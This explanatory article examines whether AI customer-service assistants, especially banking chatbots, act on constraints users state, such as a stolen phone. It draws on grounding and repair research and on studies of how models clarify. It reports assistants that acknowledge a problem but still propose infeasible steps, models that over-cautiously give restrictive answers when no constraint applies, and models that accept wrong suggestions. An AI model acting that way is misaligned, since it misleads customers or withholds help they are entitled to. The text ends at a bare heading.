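# Do deployed AI assistants keep track of what users say they cannot do?

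## What does it mean to track a constraint that a user has stated?

An AI assistant tracks a constraint when a customer says they cannot take some step and the assistant's later suggestions take that into account. Many companies now have an AI assistant answer customers before any employee does. These assistants are chat programs, usually built today on a large language model, which is software trained on very large amounts of text to write replies in ordinary language. Banks adopted chatbots early. According to *Chatbots in consumer finance*, a 2023 report by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, all ten of the largest US commercial banks used them, and about 37% of the US population had dealt with a bank's chatbot in 2022.

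Suppose a bank customer cannot log in and tells the bank's assistant that their phone was stolen. The assistant replies that it is sorry to hear that and offers to text a code to the phone. The customer cannot read the code, and the thief might see it.

"My phone was stolen" is a *stated constraint*, something the user has said about their own situation that rules out some actions. The offer of a texted code is an *infeasible proposal*, a suggestion or request by the assistant that is ruled out by a constraint the user has already stated. The *remaining options* are the remedies the bank offers that no stated constraint rules out, which might include visiting a branch with a passport. If the customer adds that they are abroad for the next month, that rules out the visit too, and there may be no remaining options. In a conversation between two people, the theft would become common ground (what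 both take themselves to know and accept together). If one of them then made an offer that ignored the theft, the conversation would need repair, the work of sorting out a misunderstanding.

Real customers run into this. One person complained to the Bureau about a debt collection notice from a company with which they had no account. The company's online chat kept redirecting them to log in. "I don't have an account, how can I login?" the customer wrote. Much of the industry still used simple rule-based chatbots then, so the chat may not have involved a language model. Banks have since begun building language-model assistants for customers in trouble. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes one developed at the British bank NatWest, which questions people reporting fraud, scams or disputed transactions and routes them to the right team.

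### Constraints, instructions, preferences and policies

In research on language models, "constraint" mostly means an instruction about the reply rather than a limit on what the user can do. *StateWise* (2026) trains models on constraints such as "write in capitals", "use at most 80 words" and "never use the word 'very'", each paired with a small program that checks whether the reply complied. *SEQUOR* (2026) starts its test conversations with a rule the model must follow in every response. A program can verify an 80-word limit by counting, but it can't verify that way whether a proposal works for someone without a phone, because the answer depends on what the proposal requires of the person. A model could obey every length limit and still text a code to a user's stolen phone.

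Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, explicitly distinguish constraints in the instruction from constraints in the situation. Their benchmark, a set of 230 written scenarios in which people ask for advice, centers on what they call a hard constraint, "a real-world fact making the obvious answer wrong". Raters score whether a reply advances the user's goal separately from whether it takes the hard constraint into account. The separation is useful because a reply can do well on the goal and badly on the constraint. For example, clear instructions for entering a texted code would be good advice for other people but not for a user who cannot use one.

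A preference is weaker than a constraint. A user who says "I'd rather not go to a branch" has left that option open, and if no other remains, the assistant may reasonably suggest it again and explain why. People do not always make the difference clear. In *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), a test built around a simulated bank, one simulated customer calls zero overdraft fees "non-negotiable", though she is able to open an account with fees and simply refuses to. An assistant that treated every refusal as an impossibility would run out of options too early. When "I can't really get to a branch" could express either a preference or a constraint, the assistant can ask which the user means.

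A constraint that a user states differs from a rule set by the *operator*, the company that deploys an assistant and sets its instructions, tools and policies. In another of the scenarios by Shi and colleagues, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the bank to freeze a card, but the bank's policies for that card require the assistant to cancel it instead. The bank could change that policy, whereas nobody can waive a constraint like the stolen phone. The policy determines which remedies the bank offers, and the user's constraint rules some of them out.

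A constraint can rule out things the user doesn't mention. The customer mentioned a phone, but not the authenticator app on it that generates login codes, the approval prompts in the bank's own app, or a call back to the same number. Ariel and Laban account for this when they grade difficulty, calling a scenario "obvious" if it states the constraint outright and "moderate" if the reader has to infer it by combining parts of the message.

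Models can fail badly when a constraint is entirely unstated. In a well-known test question, a user says that their car needs cleaning and the car wash is 100 metres away, then asks whether to walk or drive. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) put six phrasings of the question to seven models, and six of the models preferred walking every time, although the car has to be at the car wash to be cleaned. The stolen phone is an easier case because the customer has stated the central fact and the assistant only has to infer its consequences. Those consequences can still be uncertain, since the authenticator app might also be on a tablet at home. Asking "do you have the app on another device?" is not an infeasible proposal, but saying "open your authenticator app" probably is.

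### Four steps, and how each can fail

Tracking a stated constraint takes four steps.

1. **Register the statement.** The assistant has to treat "my phone was stolen" as a fact that bears on what comes next. If it files the whole message under "login problem", the theft is lost at once. Older chatbots were prone to this. Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues (2024), in *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning*, explain that such systems sorted each message into one of a fixed list of intents, usually without regard to what came before. "I lost my wallet" fits several card-related tasks and exactly matches none.

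2. **Keep it.** The fact has to survive the next few exchanges, about the account number, say, or a recent payment. If it does not, the assistant may start well and offer the texted code five messages later. Keeping a constraint also means letting go of it when it lapses, because the customer may recover the phone or move the number to a new one. *StateWise* handles the equivalent for formatting rules by letting the user add, amend or revoke a rule and keeping a separate record of those no longer in force. Circumstances change in the same way: Shi and colleagues script one simulated customer to reveal, once the assistant has frozen three debit cards, that one of them was in a jacket pocket.

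3. **Work out what it rules out.** This takes knowledge of the bank as well as of phones. Somebody has to know that "verify with a one-time passcode" means a text message. An assistant that fails here gives up on texting and suggests the authenticator app on the same stolen phone.

4. **Let that govern the next proposal.** The assistant in the example expressed sympathy about the theft and then offered the code anyway. It had plainly registered the statement, so either it never drew the consequence or it drew it and proposed the code regardless.

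A transcript alone will often not show whether the third or the fourth step failed, but there is evidence that a model can complete the third and still fail at the fourth. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, studied questions like the car-wash one. They used two models whose internals can be inspected, and trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity to tell whether the hidden constraint applied. It was right 94.5% of the time for one model and 88% for the other, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Yet GPT-OSS-20B tended to leave the constraint out of its answers, and copying in the internal activity from a version of the question that spelled the constraint out barely changed its choice. So the information was present but had little effect on the decision. The study covered only implied constraints in single questions, so it can't be used to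 estimate how often a bank's assistant fails this way.

Li and colleagues also found the reverse error in seven of their 14 models, which tended to give the cautious answer even after the researchers had removed the constraint. In the bank example, that would mean sending a customer to a branch even though they have their phone. An assistant that never offers to text a code would avoid the infeasible proposal in the example without tracking what the customer had said.

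*Intent-Driven Situation Tracking for User-Centric Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) describes a system that performs the fourth step correctly. When a fact rules out a course of action, the system blocks it, records the reason, and looks for another that still meets the user's original requirements. For example, if an airline doesn't allow changes to a certain class of ticket, the system stops trying to change the ticket and moves to cancelling and rebooking. It gets that fact from the airline's records. A fact like "My phone was stolen" is harder to catch because it comes from the customer, who could phrase it in many ways.

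### What each part of an assistant receives

A deployed assistant is several pieces of software joined together, and most of them receive only part of the conversation.

The language model usually receives more information than any other part of the system. It gets the transcript, up to a limit, and writes or selects the reply. Meincke and Terwiesch (2025), in *Reimagining Customer Service Journeys with LLMs*, note that most chatbots start each conversation with no record of earlier ones, so a customer who explained the theft yesterday will have to explain it again. The operator may also shorten the history within a single conversation. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-in-the-Loop*, describe a deployed customer-service system that trims the conversation to a set number of turns and characters before any model receives it.

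The model receives the operator's instructions, or system prompt, along with the conversation. The operator writes them before the customer arrives, so they can already contain a proposal that the customer cannot carry out. *OffTopicEval* (2025) includes a sample prompt for a bank assistant, written for a research test, which lists among its duties explaining how to "freeze a lost card using the app". That advice is sound for someone who has lost only a card, but useless if they lost their phone too.

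The model receives help articles through retrieval, in which a search component compares a query with the company's documents and passes on the closest matches. In the design that Bocklisch and colleagues describe, the query is the customer's latest message. If that message is "OK, so how do I get back in?", the search will probably return the standard login article, whose first step is probably a texted code.

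Many operators also use scripted flows, which are fixed sequences of steps that a developer writes in advance. A flow for sending money collects a recipient and an amount, stores each in a labelled slot, and starts the transfer. Bocklisch and colleagues call a conversation in which the customer supplies every item on request the "happy path". In their design, the language model turns each message into commands from a short list: start or cancel a flow, fill a slot, make small talk, look something up, ask for clarification, or hand the customer to a person. No command records that the customer is unable to do something. A developer could add a slot for this, but would have to anticipate the need. Scripts do run the same way every time, though, and a customer cannot talk the model into skipping a check. They can also be cheaper. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise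 Customer Support Workflows* (2026) prints a test prompt for a bank's support chat, which includes a reminder that using a ready-made procedure costs the bank less than writing to the client.

Finally, the assistant uses tools, which are functions for tasks such as looking up an account or freezing a card. A tool receives only the values that the model or the surrounding code passes to it. Wu and colleagues' system has a rule engine that checks company policy against fields in the customer's record. If the customer mentions a theft in chat, those fields won't include it unless something writes it there.

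These gaps can add up in the same system. It resets its stored state when the topic changes, so that details of one problem do not leak into another. It might well treat a customer who reports a stolen phone and then asks about logging in as having changed topic. In the last step, a language model picks a help article, asks for clarification or hands over to a person. If it picks an article, the reply text comes from that article, so even a model that had followed the customer perfectly would still be choosing among texts written for people with phones. In one of the offline evaluations, the model making this choice received only the customer's last message and the candidate articles, so no model could respect a constraint stated two messages earlier.

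### Containment and doom loops

*Escalation* is the decision to stop handling a case automatically and pass it to a person when the assistant cannot help. The *handoff* is the transfer itself, including what the employee learns about the case. Operators often make escalation hard on purpose. In Shi and colleagues' simulated bank, if the assistant could handle a customer's problem itself, the system prompt lets it transfer the customer only after the customer has asked for a person four times, unless a specific policy provides otherwise.

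One reason is cost, and a common measure of success reflects it. The *containment rate* is the share of conversations that end without reaching a paid employee. Decagon's *What is chatbot containment rate*, a glossary entry from a company that sells customer-service assistants, distinguishes a strict count from a loose one. The strict count requires the customer to confirm that the problem is solved, or at least not to contact a person within a set time, typically 24 hours. The loose count includes every session in which nobody pressed the button for a human, so a locked-out customer who gives up and closes the chat counts as a success. Operators can separate these cases, as Google Cloud's *Voice virtual agent dashboard* does by counting abandoned calls separately from escalated ones.

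A *doom loop* is a series of automated replies that neither solves the customer's problem nor offers a way out. The CFPB used the term in its report, and it was still in use in October 2026, when *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot 'doom loops' in New York* (Gold, 2026) applied it to the target of a rule that would make businesses connect stuck customers to a person quickly. A single texted code is not a doom loop, but it becomes one if the customer objects, the assistant apologises and offers the code again, and no route to an employee appears. Doom loops also happen to people who have stated no constraint, for instance because the chatbot can't handle their question.

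### Respecting a constraint without granting an exception

None of this means the bank has to let the customer in. A thief can also type "my phone was stolen", and making it easier to get back into an account also makes it easier for a fraudster to get in. *FraudBench* (2026), which tests banking assistants against simulated fraudsters, treats identity verification as the most important safeguard its assistants control.

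The stolen phone removes one way of proving identity, but the customer still has to prove it. In the lost-wallet conversation that Shi and colleagues print, the customer gives an email address, a date of birth and a phone number, and the assistant finds the matching record and logs the verification without texting a code. *FraudBench*, which reuses the same simulated bank, has its assistants check two of four fields. A real bank may well consider such checks too weak for restoring access to an account and insist on seeing a passport at a branch. That stricter requirement would still respect the constraint if the customer can get to a branch.

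In the example, a good assistant would therefore tell the customer that a texted code won't work now, that the bank still has to confirm their identity, and which ways of doing so remain. If none remain, it would say so and pass the case to a person, who may also have to refuse. If a bank can confirm identity only by sending a code to the customer's phone, its recovery procedure has a gap, and even an assistant that tracks constraints perfectly can only tell the customer about it.

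## What should happen when someone says "I can't do that"?

When someone says they can't do something, the listener's next suggestion should take that into account. If it doesn't, the speaker should be able to point that out and get a better one. People do this routinely, and psychologists and sociologists have described in detail how it works. Their descriptions help identify what goes wrong when a bank's assistant offers to text a code to a stolen phone.

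### How a statement becomes common ground

Saying something doesn't by itself make it common ground. The listener may be distracted, mishear a word, or think "she" means someone else, and then the two people have different ideas of what they have established. Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, criticised theories of conversation for skipping this problem. Most theories assumed that listeners always understand, and a few assumed that they have understood unless something suggests otherwise. Clark and Schaefer argue that people also look for positive signs of understanding, and call this process *grounding*.

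A contribution to a conversation has two phases. In the presentation phase, the speaker says something to a partner. In the acceptance phase, the partner gives evidence of having understood it, and the speaker decides whether that evidence is good enough. In one of Clark and Schaefer's examples, taken from a recorded British conversation, a man asks "how much does Norman get off". His partner says "pardon", hears the question again, and answers "oh, only Friday and Monday". The man can't be sure he has succeeded in asking his question until he hears that answer and lets it stand. If his partner had answered "about six hundred pounds a month", that would have shown a misunderstanding, and the two would have needed several more turns to clear it up.

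How much evidence of understanding people need depends on the purpose of the conversation. Both people need to believe that the partner has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, add that understanding can never be perfect, so people aim for what the purpose requires. Callers to directory enquiries take more care over a phone number than friends take over gossip. Brennan, in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, describes Don, who is arranging by email to meet Michael at a restaurant and may telephone if no reply comes. When someone says their phone has been stolen, "Oh no, I'm sorry" is enough from a friend, who only needs to understand that it is bad news. The same reply is not enough from a bank that is about to check the customer's identity, because the bank needs to understand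 that a text to that number won't reach the customer.

Two people in a conversation also try to limit their combined effort to be understood, which Clark and Schaefer call the principle of least collaborative effort. This probably explains why the customer says "my phone was stolen" and leaves the bank to infer what that rules out.

The partner's evidence comes in five main types, which Clark and Schaefer rank roughly from weakest to strongest. From a bank employee who has just heard about the theft, they might look like this:

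1. Continued attention: the employee keeps listening and doesn't look puzzled.
2. Starting a relevant next contribution: the employee asks for the account number.
3. Acknowledgement: the employee nods or says "I see".
4. Demonstration: the employee says "so you won't be getting our texts".
5. Display: the employee repeats "your phone was stolen" word for word.

The ranking suits people better than software. A person who reads a phone number back has shown that they heard it, but a program can copy any sentence, so word-for-word repetition by an assistant proves very little.

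Clark and Brennan call the relevant next turn "ordinarily an excellent piece of positive evidence", although Clark and Schaefer rank it second-lowest. The two views are compatible if the strength of the evidence depends on what the turn contains. Clark and Schaefer point out that answering "about a hundred miles" when asked how far it is from Huddersfield to Coventry shows that the speaker heard a question about distance. By contrast, a bank employee could ask "What's your account number?" in response to almost any customer's problem, so the question reveals little about how the employee understood this one.

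A speaker can also fail to contribute at all. In another of the British recordings, a man asks his friend for the name of a boy the friend has mentioned. The friend carries on talking about something else, and the man drops the question. Clark and Schaefer conclude that he failed to contribute. By that test, a customer whose statement gets no relevant response has not yet told the bank about the theft, even though the words are in the transcript.

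The bank can reserve judgement on whether the theft happened and still avoid proposing a step that would be useless if it did. *Redundancy in Collaborative Dialogue*, a study of problem-solving conversations, separates understanding a statement from accepting it. It also notes that hearers often don't say whether they accept a statement, so the speaker has to infer this from what the hearer says next.

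### How people repair misunderstandings

Grounding often needs a second attempt. *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, 1977) describes how people make one. The paper comes from conversation analysis, the close study of recorded talk. It uses the word "repair" rather than "correction" because people often go back over things that contain no mistake, for instance while searching for a name. Whatever needs attention is called the *trouble source*. Either the person who produced it or the other person can initiate a repair, and either can complete it, which gives four combinations. The person who starts a repair often leaves the other to finish it, and some attempts fail.

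| Who initiates | Who completes | Example from Schegloff and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Speaker | A speaker says "this year", then changes it to "this quarter" |
| Listener | Speaker | Told that Al is here, a listener asks "He is?" and gets the reply "Well, he was" |
| Speaker | Listener | A speaker can't think of a Mr Watts's first name, and the listener supplies "Dan" |
| Listener | Listener | A speaker says some people were "playing around", and the listener changes it to "fooling around" |

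Speakers mostly start repairs on their own words and usually finish them before their turn ends. Listeners mainly start repairs in the turn immediately after the trouble source.

Listeners often signal trouble and leave the speaker to fix it. In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) filmed relatives and friends chatting in 12 languages from eight language families, including Dutch, Lao, Siwu (spoken in Ghana) and Argentine Sign Language. They marked every such case in 48.5 hours of conversation, around four hours per language, and found 2,053, or about one every 1.4 minutes.

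The listeners' signals fell into three types. An open request, such as "Huh?", doesn't identify the problem. With a restricted request, such as "Who?", the listener asks about one part of what the speaker said. With a restricted offer, such as "She had a boy?", the listener proposes an interpretation for the speaker to confirm. Listeners tended to choose the most specific type they could, although "Huh?" would have been less work for them. They fell back on open requests when there was noise or when they were busy with something else. Dingemanse and colleagues see an element of altruism in this, because a specific question leaves the speaker with less to do.

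The rate of one repair every 1.4 minutes is not a benchmark for customer service, because it comes from relaxed talk between people who know each other. It also leaves out repairs that speakers start themselves, which include every time a customer corrects an assistant.

Sometimes the listener replies without noticing a misunderstanding, and the original speaker discovers it from the reply. The speaker's correction is called a *third-position repair* because it comes after the misunderstood utterance and the reply. Schegloff (1992), in *Repair after Next Turn*, gives an example from a civil defence headquarters. A press officer asked the chief engineer which ones were closed and which were open, and the engineer began pointing them out. "I don't mean on the shelters, I mean on the roads," said the press officer. The engineer said "Oh!" and started again.

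Schegloff found that such repairs draw on four components, which nearly always come in the same order:

- an opening word, usually "no"
- an acceptance of the reply, used almost only when the listener has wrongly heard a complaint and apologised or made an excuse ("that's okay")
- a rejection of the misreading ("I don't mean on the shelters")
- the repair proper, which often begins with "I mean"

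Many repairs leave out some of these. The repair gives the listener another chance to reply, so they can respond differently.

A third-position repair can come long after the words that were misunderstood. A teenager phoned a radio show and said that suburban kids who "rob" are usually not after the object itself. A page and a half of transcript later, the host mentioned a kid who robs a store, and the caller explained that he had meant things like broken windows at schools. He couldn't correct the host until the host's words showed the misunderstanding. Similarly, a customer can still object if an assistant first offers a texted code ten messages after the customer mentioned the theft.

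Schegloff calls this kind of repair part of the last defence that conversation regularly provides against misunderstanding. If people miss it, they may not get another chance to clear up the misunderstanding. *Addressing a Source of Trouble Outside of the Repair Space* (Ekberg, 2012) examines one of the rare cases in which they get one, and Schegloff's own material includes another. During the Vietnam War, a caller told a radio host that American troops were "there" under the United Nations. The caller meant Korea but the host thought he meant Vietnam, and by the end they were nearly shouting. The caller later rang back with a page reference from an almanac, they discovered the mix-up, and the host apologised.

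### The locked-out customer, message by message

The bank customer writes, "I can't log in. My phone was stolen." This message is a presentation, and the customer now needs evidence that the bank has understood it well enough to help.

The assistant's reply begins "I'm sorry to hear that." Clark and Brennan would class this as an acknowledgement, like "gosh" or "really". The same words would suit a burst pipe or a cancelled flight, so they show at most that the assistant has recognised bad news. They don't show whether it has understood what the user can no longer do because of the theft.

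Even people can respond sympathetically in the middle of a complete misunderstanding. In one of Schegloff's recordings, a woman asks her sister whether the sister's husband has been playing golf. The sister thinks the question is about herself and says she can't go out in a boat for a long time. The first woman says "Awww", doesn't correct the mistake, and then asks about the husband again.

An acknowledgement can also hide a failure. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (Bensen, 2026) describes a coding session in which the user planned to rejoin a software framework later but needed to get away from it that day. The model replied "Got it. That's the right call today", and then listed rejoining the framework later among the things they would not do. A user skimming that reply could easily have stopped at "Got it" and missed the mistake. This is one exchange from Bensen's own work, so it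 doesn't show how often this happens.

The assistant then offers to text a code. The offer only makes sense if the customer still has the phone, so it is strong evidence that the assistant has not taken the theft into account.

A workable proposal is weaker evidence that the assistant did use what the customer said. If the assistant had said "please bring your passport to a branch", it might have been taking the theft into account, or it might send everyone to a branch. "Texts won't reach you at the moment, so please bring your passport to a branch" is much better because it states what the assistant has understood as well as acting on it. The customer can then correct a wrong inference, for example by replying that they have already moved their number to a new phone.

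Offering to text a code to a customer who no longer has their phone does some harm of its own, because the offer takes for granted that they can read texts. Clark and Schaefer quote the philosopher David Lewis's observation that when someone says something that requires a missing presupposition, the presupposition "springs into existence". For example, a speaker who says "even Connie has read *Ulysses*" gets listeners to take for granted that others have read it too. After hearing "I'll text you a code", the customer has to object or let the conversation continue as if they still had the phone.

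The customer writes, "I just told you my phone was stolen." This message comes where a third-position repair would, and like such repairs, it goes back over the customer's own earlier words. Its form is unusual, though. The common form, "No, I mean I can't get texts", rewords the original in case it was unclear. Schegloff found few repairs that just repeat the original. By writing "I just told you", the customer treats the original as perfectly clear and the theft as something the bank already knows, so the message is a complaint as well as a repair.

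Schegloff's civil defence recordings contain a similar exchange. The director asked about the weather, and the engineer answered with wind directions, gusts and speeds, and mentioned rain. When the director asked whether it was rainy or windy, the engineer protested, muttering something like "that's what I said", but then repeated the answer in plain words. The locked-out customer can hardly put the problem more plainly than "my phone was stolen".

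The message is both a complaint and a request for repair, and an assistant may respond to only one of them. "I apologise for the frustration" answers the complaint but doesn't fix the problem. "Could you give me more details?" doesn't fix it either, because the customer has just said that the relevant detail is already there. The assistant should propose something different. Current models respond inconsistently to challenges. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) questioned five models' answers to maths problems and found that some hardly changed their answers while others accepted wrong suggestions.

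The customer might instead ask, "How would I read it?" That gives the assistant a chance to notice the problem for itself. Schegloff describes a few cases, which he calls fourth-position repairs, in which a listener realises from the speaker's follow-up that they misunderstood the speaker's original remark. In one, a visiting researcher asked a receptionist for a calendar, and the receptionist reached for the one on the desk. The visitor asked whether there was one that hung on the wall. The receptionist, who had thought the visitor only needed to look up a date, said, "Oh, you want one." An assistant could similarly reply that the code would go to the stolen phone and suggest something else.

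### When "I can't" is a way of saying no

Suppose the assistant then suggests a branch visit, and the customer answers, "I can't really get to a branch." This is harder to interpret than the customer's mention of the theft, which came before the assistant had proposed anything. "I can't" comes directly after a proposal, when the customer is expected to accept or reject it, so it at least turns the visit down. People often decline this way because it puts the blame on circumstances.

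Clark and Schaefer quote a speaker who plans to write a letter saying "I'm very sorry I cannot" teach at the institute. A reader couldn't tell from those words whether the speaker is unable to teach there or would rather not. Schegloff analyses a phone call between two sisters, Agnes and Portia, who have several times failed to meet. Portia says that she will probably see Agnes one of these days. Agnes takes this as a complaint and protests that she just couldn't get down there, and that she hadn't had five minutes the day before. Portia says that she knows, and that she isn't asking her to come. She accepts Agnes's "couldn't" as an excuse without asking what Agnes had been doing.

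Clark and Schaefer chose the letter, and Schegloff chose the phone call, to illustrate other points. These examples show that "can't" may be a polite refusal or an excuse, but not how often it is. Still, a bank's assistant can't always do what Portia did, because it may need to know whether the branch remains an option.

One question will often settle the matter, and it can be modelled on one of the three types that Dingemanse and colleagues found. "What do you mean?" leaves the customer to work out what needs explaining. "What makes it difficult?" is narrower. "Are you away from home at the moment?" offers a likely explanation that the customer can confirm in a word. If the answer is "yes, until the 30th", the assistant has learned of a constraint and when it ends. If it is "no, but it's an hour on the bus", the visit remains possible as a last resort. Asking about circumstances also avoids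 the rudeness of "can't, or won't?"

Asking why a customer can't visit a branch can't establish that they are telling the truth, and it isn't always worthwhile. If the bank could also confirm the customer's identity by video on a laptop, the assistant should offer that and doesn't need to ask why. It should ask when visiting the branch is the best option left.

### Can a machine take part in this?

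A fair objection is that grounding requires two participants and an assistant is not one. Clark and Schaefer define grounding by what both sides believe, and a language model may not have beliefs. They compare contributing to a conversation with shaking hands, which nobody can do with an unconscious partner. If the assistant is like that partner, nothing the customer types becomes common ground.

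The anthropologist Lucy Suchman came to a different doubt by watching people use a photocopier. *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* (2006) reports that Xerox had attached what it called an expert help system to a large and fairly complex copier to teach people how to operate it. As Duguid (2013) explains in *On rereading*, the idea was that if users couldn't understand the machine, engineers could design the machine to understand the users. It would identify the user's goal and carry out a plan for reaching it. Suchman found that these encounters rarely followed either the user's plan or the machine's.

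The system had trouble because, as Suchman says in an interview quoted in Women of IxD's *Challenging the Assumptions of Technology as an Automator*, it had "such a limited access to what people were actually doing" that it could not follow them just by assuming they were carrying out a plan. *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman's report on this research, argues that for an interaction to succeed, both sides need access to the situation and must find and repair differences in understanding. Two people at a copier can both see that one of them has opened the wrong tray. A system that only assumes a plan may treat the mistake as the next step and carry on, so the misunderstanding goes undetected on both sides.

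A bank's assistant similarly can't tell that the customer is on a borrowed laptop in an airport, and its login procedure may be designed as if everyone who starts it has a phone. If the customer goes quiet after being offered a code, the assistant can't tell whether they are reading, looking for an old tablet, or gone, whereas an employee on the phone might hear a sigh.

The theft isn't hidden in this way, because the customer typed it into the chat. Suchman's account therefore explains failures involving things the customer never mentioned much better than it explains an infeasible proposal, where at least one part of the assistant received the decisive fact in writing.

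As for the objection about beliefs, the customer is a participant even if the assistant isn't, and anyone can see from the customer's messages that they reported the theft and objected when the assistant offered a text. Checking this doesn't require deciding what a language model is. Schegloff's method is similar. He judges understanding by what people display and what they let pass, and he warns that even an "oh" marks an event in the conversation, not necessarily the moment when someone learns something. The objection about beliefs is a good reason not to say that a bank's assistant shares common ground with a customer in Clark and Schaefer's full sense, but it doesn't excuse the offer of a text.

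An observer can learn much less from a customer's silence than from an objection. Schegloff notes that misunderstood speakers sometimes let the mistake go, so the absence of a repair doesn't guarantee that the reply was right. His account is also meant for ordinary conversation, and he cites research that found no third-position repair in job interviews, where one side may not feel free to correct the other. People may hold back with machines for other reasons. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) reports a 2016 finding by Corti and Gillespie that people are less likely to start a repair when they know they are addressing an artificial agent. Some customers may therefore close the chat after a mistaken offer without ever writing "I just told you".

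## Do AI assistants notice and repair misunderstandings?

AI assistants do not reliably notice or repair misunderstandings. They seldom check whether they have understood a user, and when the user questions a reply, some keep a wrong answer while others drop a right one. Most of the evidence comes from general chat, trivia and maths problems, so it may not fully apply to situations such as a bank customer whose phone was stolen.

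### How often models check their understanding

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, took 300 conversations between people: 100 emotional support chats, 100 English lessons and 100 attempts to persuade someone to give to charity. For each message the supporter, teacher or persuader wrote, the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the preceding conversation and had it write the next message, so each of these human messages had a GPT-3.5 counterpart written in the same context.

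GPT-4 then labelled the messages for three grounding acts. A clarification question checks what the other person meant. For example, a student claims to be the leader of the class and the teacher asks, "Oh, like a head girl?" A follow-up question asks for more information about something the listener has understood, such as "Are you happy about the new position?" An acknowledgement, such as "I see", counted only if the message contained nothing else.

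GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain these acts. This is the mean of the decreases for follow-up questions (64.3%), acknowledgements (83.4%) and clarification questions (84.8%). The clarification figure covers only the English lessons, because GPT-3.5 asked no clarification questions in the other two settings. People also asked few of them. They made up about 4% of the teachers' messages and 3% of the supporters'.

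Training seems to be part of the cause. Developers often train a model on pairs of replies, teaching it to write more like the one that a person or another model preferred. In one public dataset of such pairs, questions appeared in 13.8% of the preferred replies and 18.4% of the rejected ones. When Shaikh and colleagues trained an open model on this dataset, its use of grounding acts matched people's less and less as training went on. Telling GPT-3.5 to ask more questions raised the share of its support-chat messages with follow-up questions from 11% to 42%, above the 28% for people. It still often asked them at different points than people did.

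GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and these were simulated replies. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, turned to records of real use. They analysed 55,344 conversations from WildChat, a collection of chats with OpenAI's models by people who agreed to share them in return for free access, and 13,100 from Microsoft's Bing Chat. For comparison they used 490 conversations from MultiWOZ, in which one person plays the assistant for another. GPT-4o-mini labelled each message, using three groups of acts:

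- **Advancing** acts build on something understood. They include acknowledgements, follow-up questions and any other relevant next turn.
- **Disambiguating** acts deal with uncertainty. A speaker can ask for clarification, or "overrespond" by supplying much more than the other person asked for.
- **Addressing** acts respond to a failure. A user may repair it ("I meant do it in JavaScript, not Python"), reword the request, or abandon the session and start again.

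Users clarified something in 6% of their messages and models in 2%. Users also asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions as models did. The paper's abstract describes models as three times less likely than humans to clarify and sixteen times less likely to follow up, but the humans in that comparison are the users. The people playing assistants in MultiWOZ also clarified in only 2% of their messages, so the clarification result may reflect how much users had to clear up more than any reluctance peculiar to models. The follow-up result is stronger evidence of a difference between models and human assistants, because MultiWOZ users asked only 1.7 times as many follow-up questions as the human assistants did. Shaikh and colleagues warn that differences between the tasks in the three collections make direct comparison difficult.

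Models differed more from people in overresponding, which accounted for 45% of the models' messages and 5% of the human assistants'. A bank's assistant would be overresponding if it gave the locked-out customer six ways to log in, four of which need the stolen phone. The customer could probably find a usable one, but would have to rule out the others, which the assistant should have done.

Models also acknowledged too much in these logs, whereas the 2023 study found that they acknowledged too little. Some of the difference may come from the counting, because the earlier study ignored acknowledgements that opened a longer message. A bank customer is likely to meet this kind of acknowledgement. An assistant that says "I understand" and then offers to text a code gives what Shaikh and colleagues call a false sense of understanding.

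### Early trouble and later trouble

Repairs and rewordings together made up about 23% of users' messages in the two collections of chats with models, compared with 7% in MultiWOZ. Some users gave up on the conversation. Among WildChat users with several sessions, 10.7% of sessions began with a corrected or reworded version of a request from the previous 30 minutes.

Failures also clustered within conversations. In WildChat, the probability that a user's first message was an addressing act was 0.12, and when it was, the probability that the next one was too rose to 0.30. In Bing Chat, the rise was from 0.08 to 0.32. Shaikh and colleagues describe this as compounding, but it need not mean that one failure causes another, because some requests are hard throughout and some users phrase everything unclearly. Successes clustered as well. In WildChat, the probability of an advancing act rose from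 0.32 to 0.47 after an earlier one. A fairer test of compounding would compare second messages in conversations that started badly with those in conversations that started well. Even so, a customer who has already had to correct the assistant once is a good candidate for closer attention.

If trouble starts early, a model could try to prevent it by asking a question in its first reply. Shaikh and colleagues built a benchmark called RIFTS to test this, using 1,740 opening messages from WildChat. They selected the messages with a predictor trained to tell, from a user's message alone, what kind of act the user's next message would be. This is hard to predict, and the predictor scored only 0.61 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection 1, so they kept only the messages for which its predictions were correct and most confident.

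Each message in the test calls for a clarifying question, a follow-up question or neither, and a model passes by responding accordingly. For example, "I need to remove a heart" calls for clarification, while a request to write a reference list for an attached report needs no question. The seven models tested, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the reasoning model o3-mini, averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from random choice. They hardly ever asked anything, so they behaved correctly on 96% of the messages that needed no question but on only about 2% of the others.

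Some of those failures are debatable. RIFTS labels "What causes tailbone pain?" as needing clarification, but a list of common causes would be a good first answer. Still, 2% is so low that the models would have done badly even if half the labels were wrong. Speech may add to the problem. *Pardon?* (2026) tested models on spoken questions and found that many models that answered accurately often failed to ask for a repeat or an explanation when the researchers removed the crucial words.

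For the bank, these results matter mainly for ambiguous statements like "I can't really get to a branch", which may call for a question. They matter less for "my phone was stolen", because the customer has already said enough for the assistant to avoid the infeasible proposal without asking anything.

### People leave repair requests unanswered too

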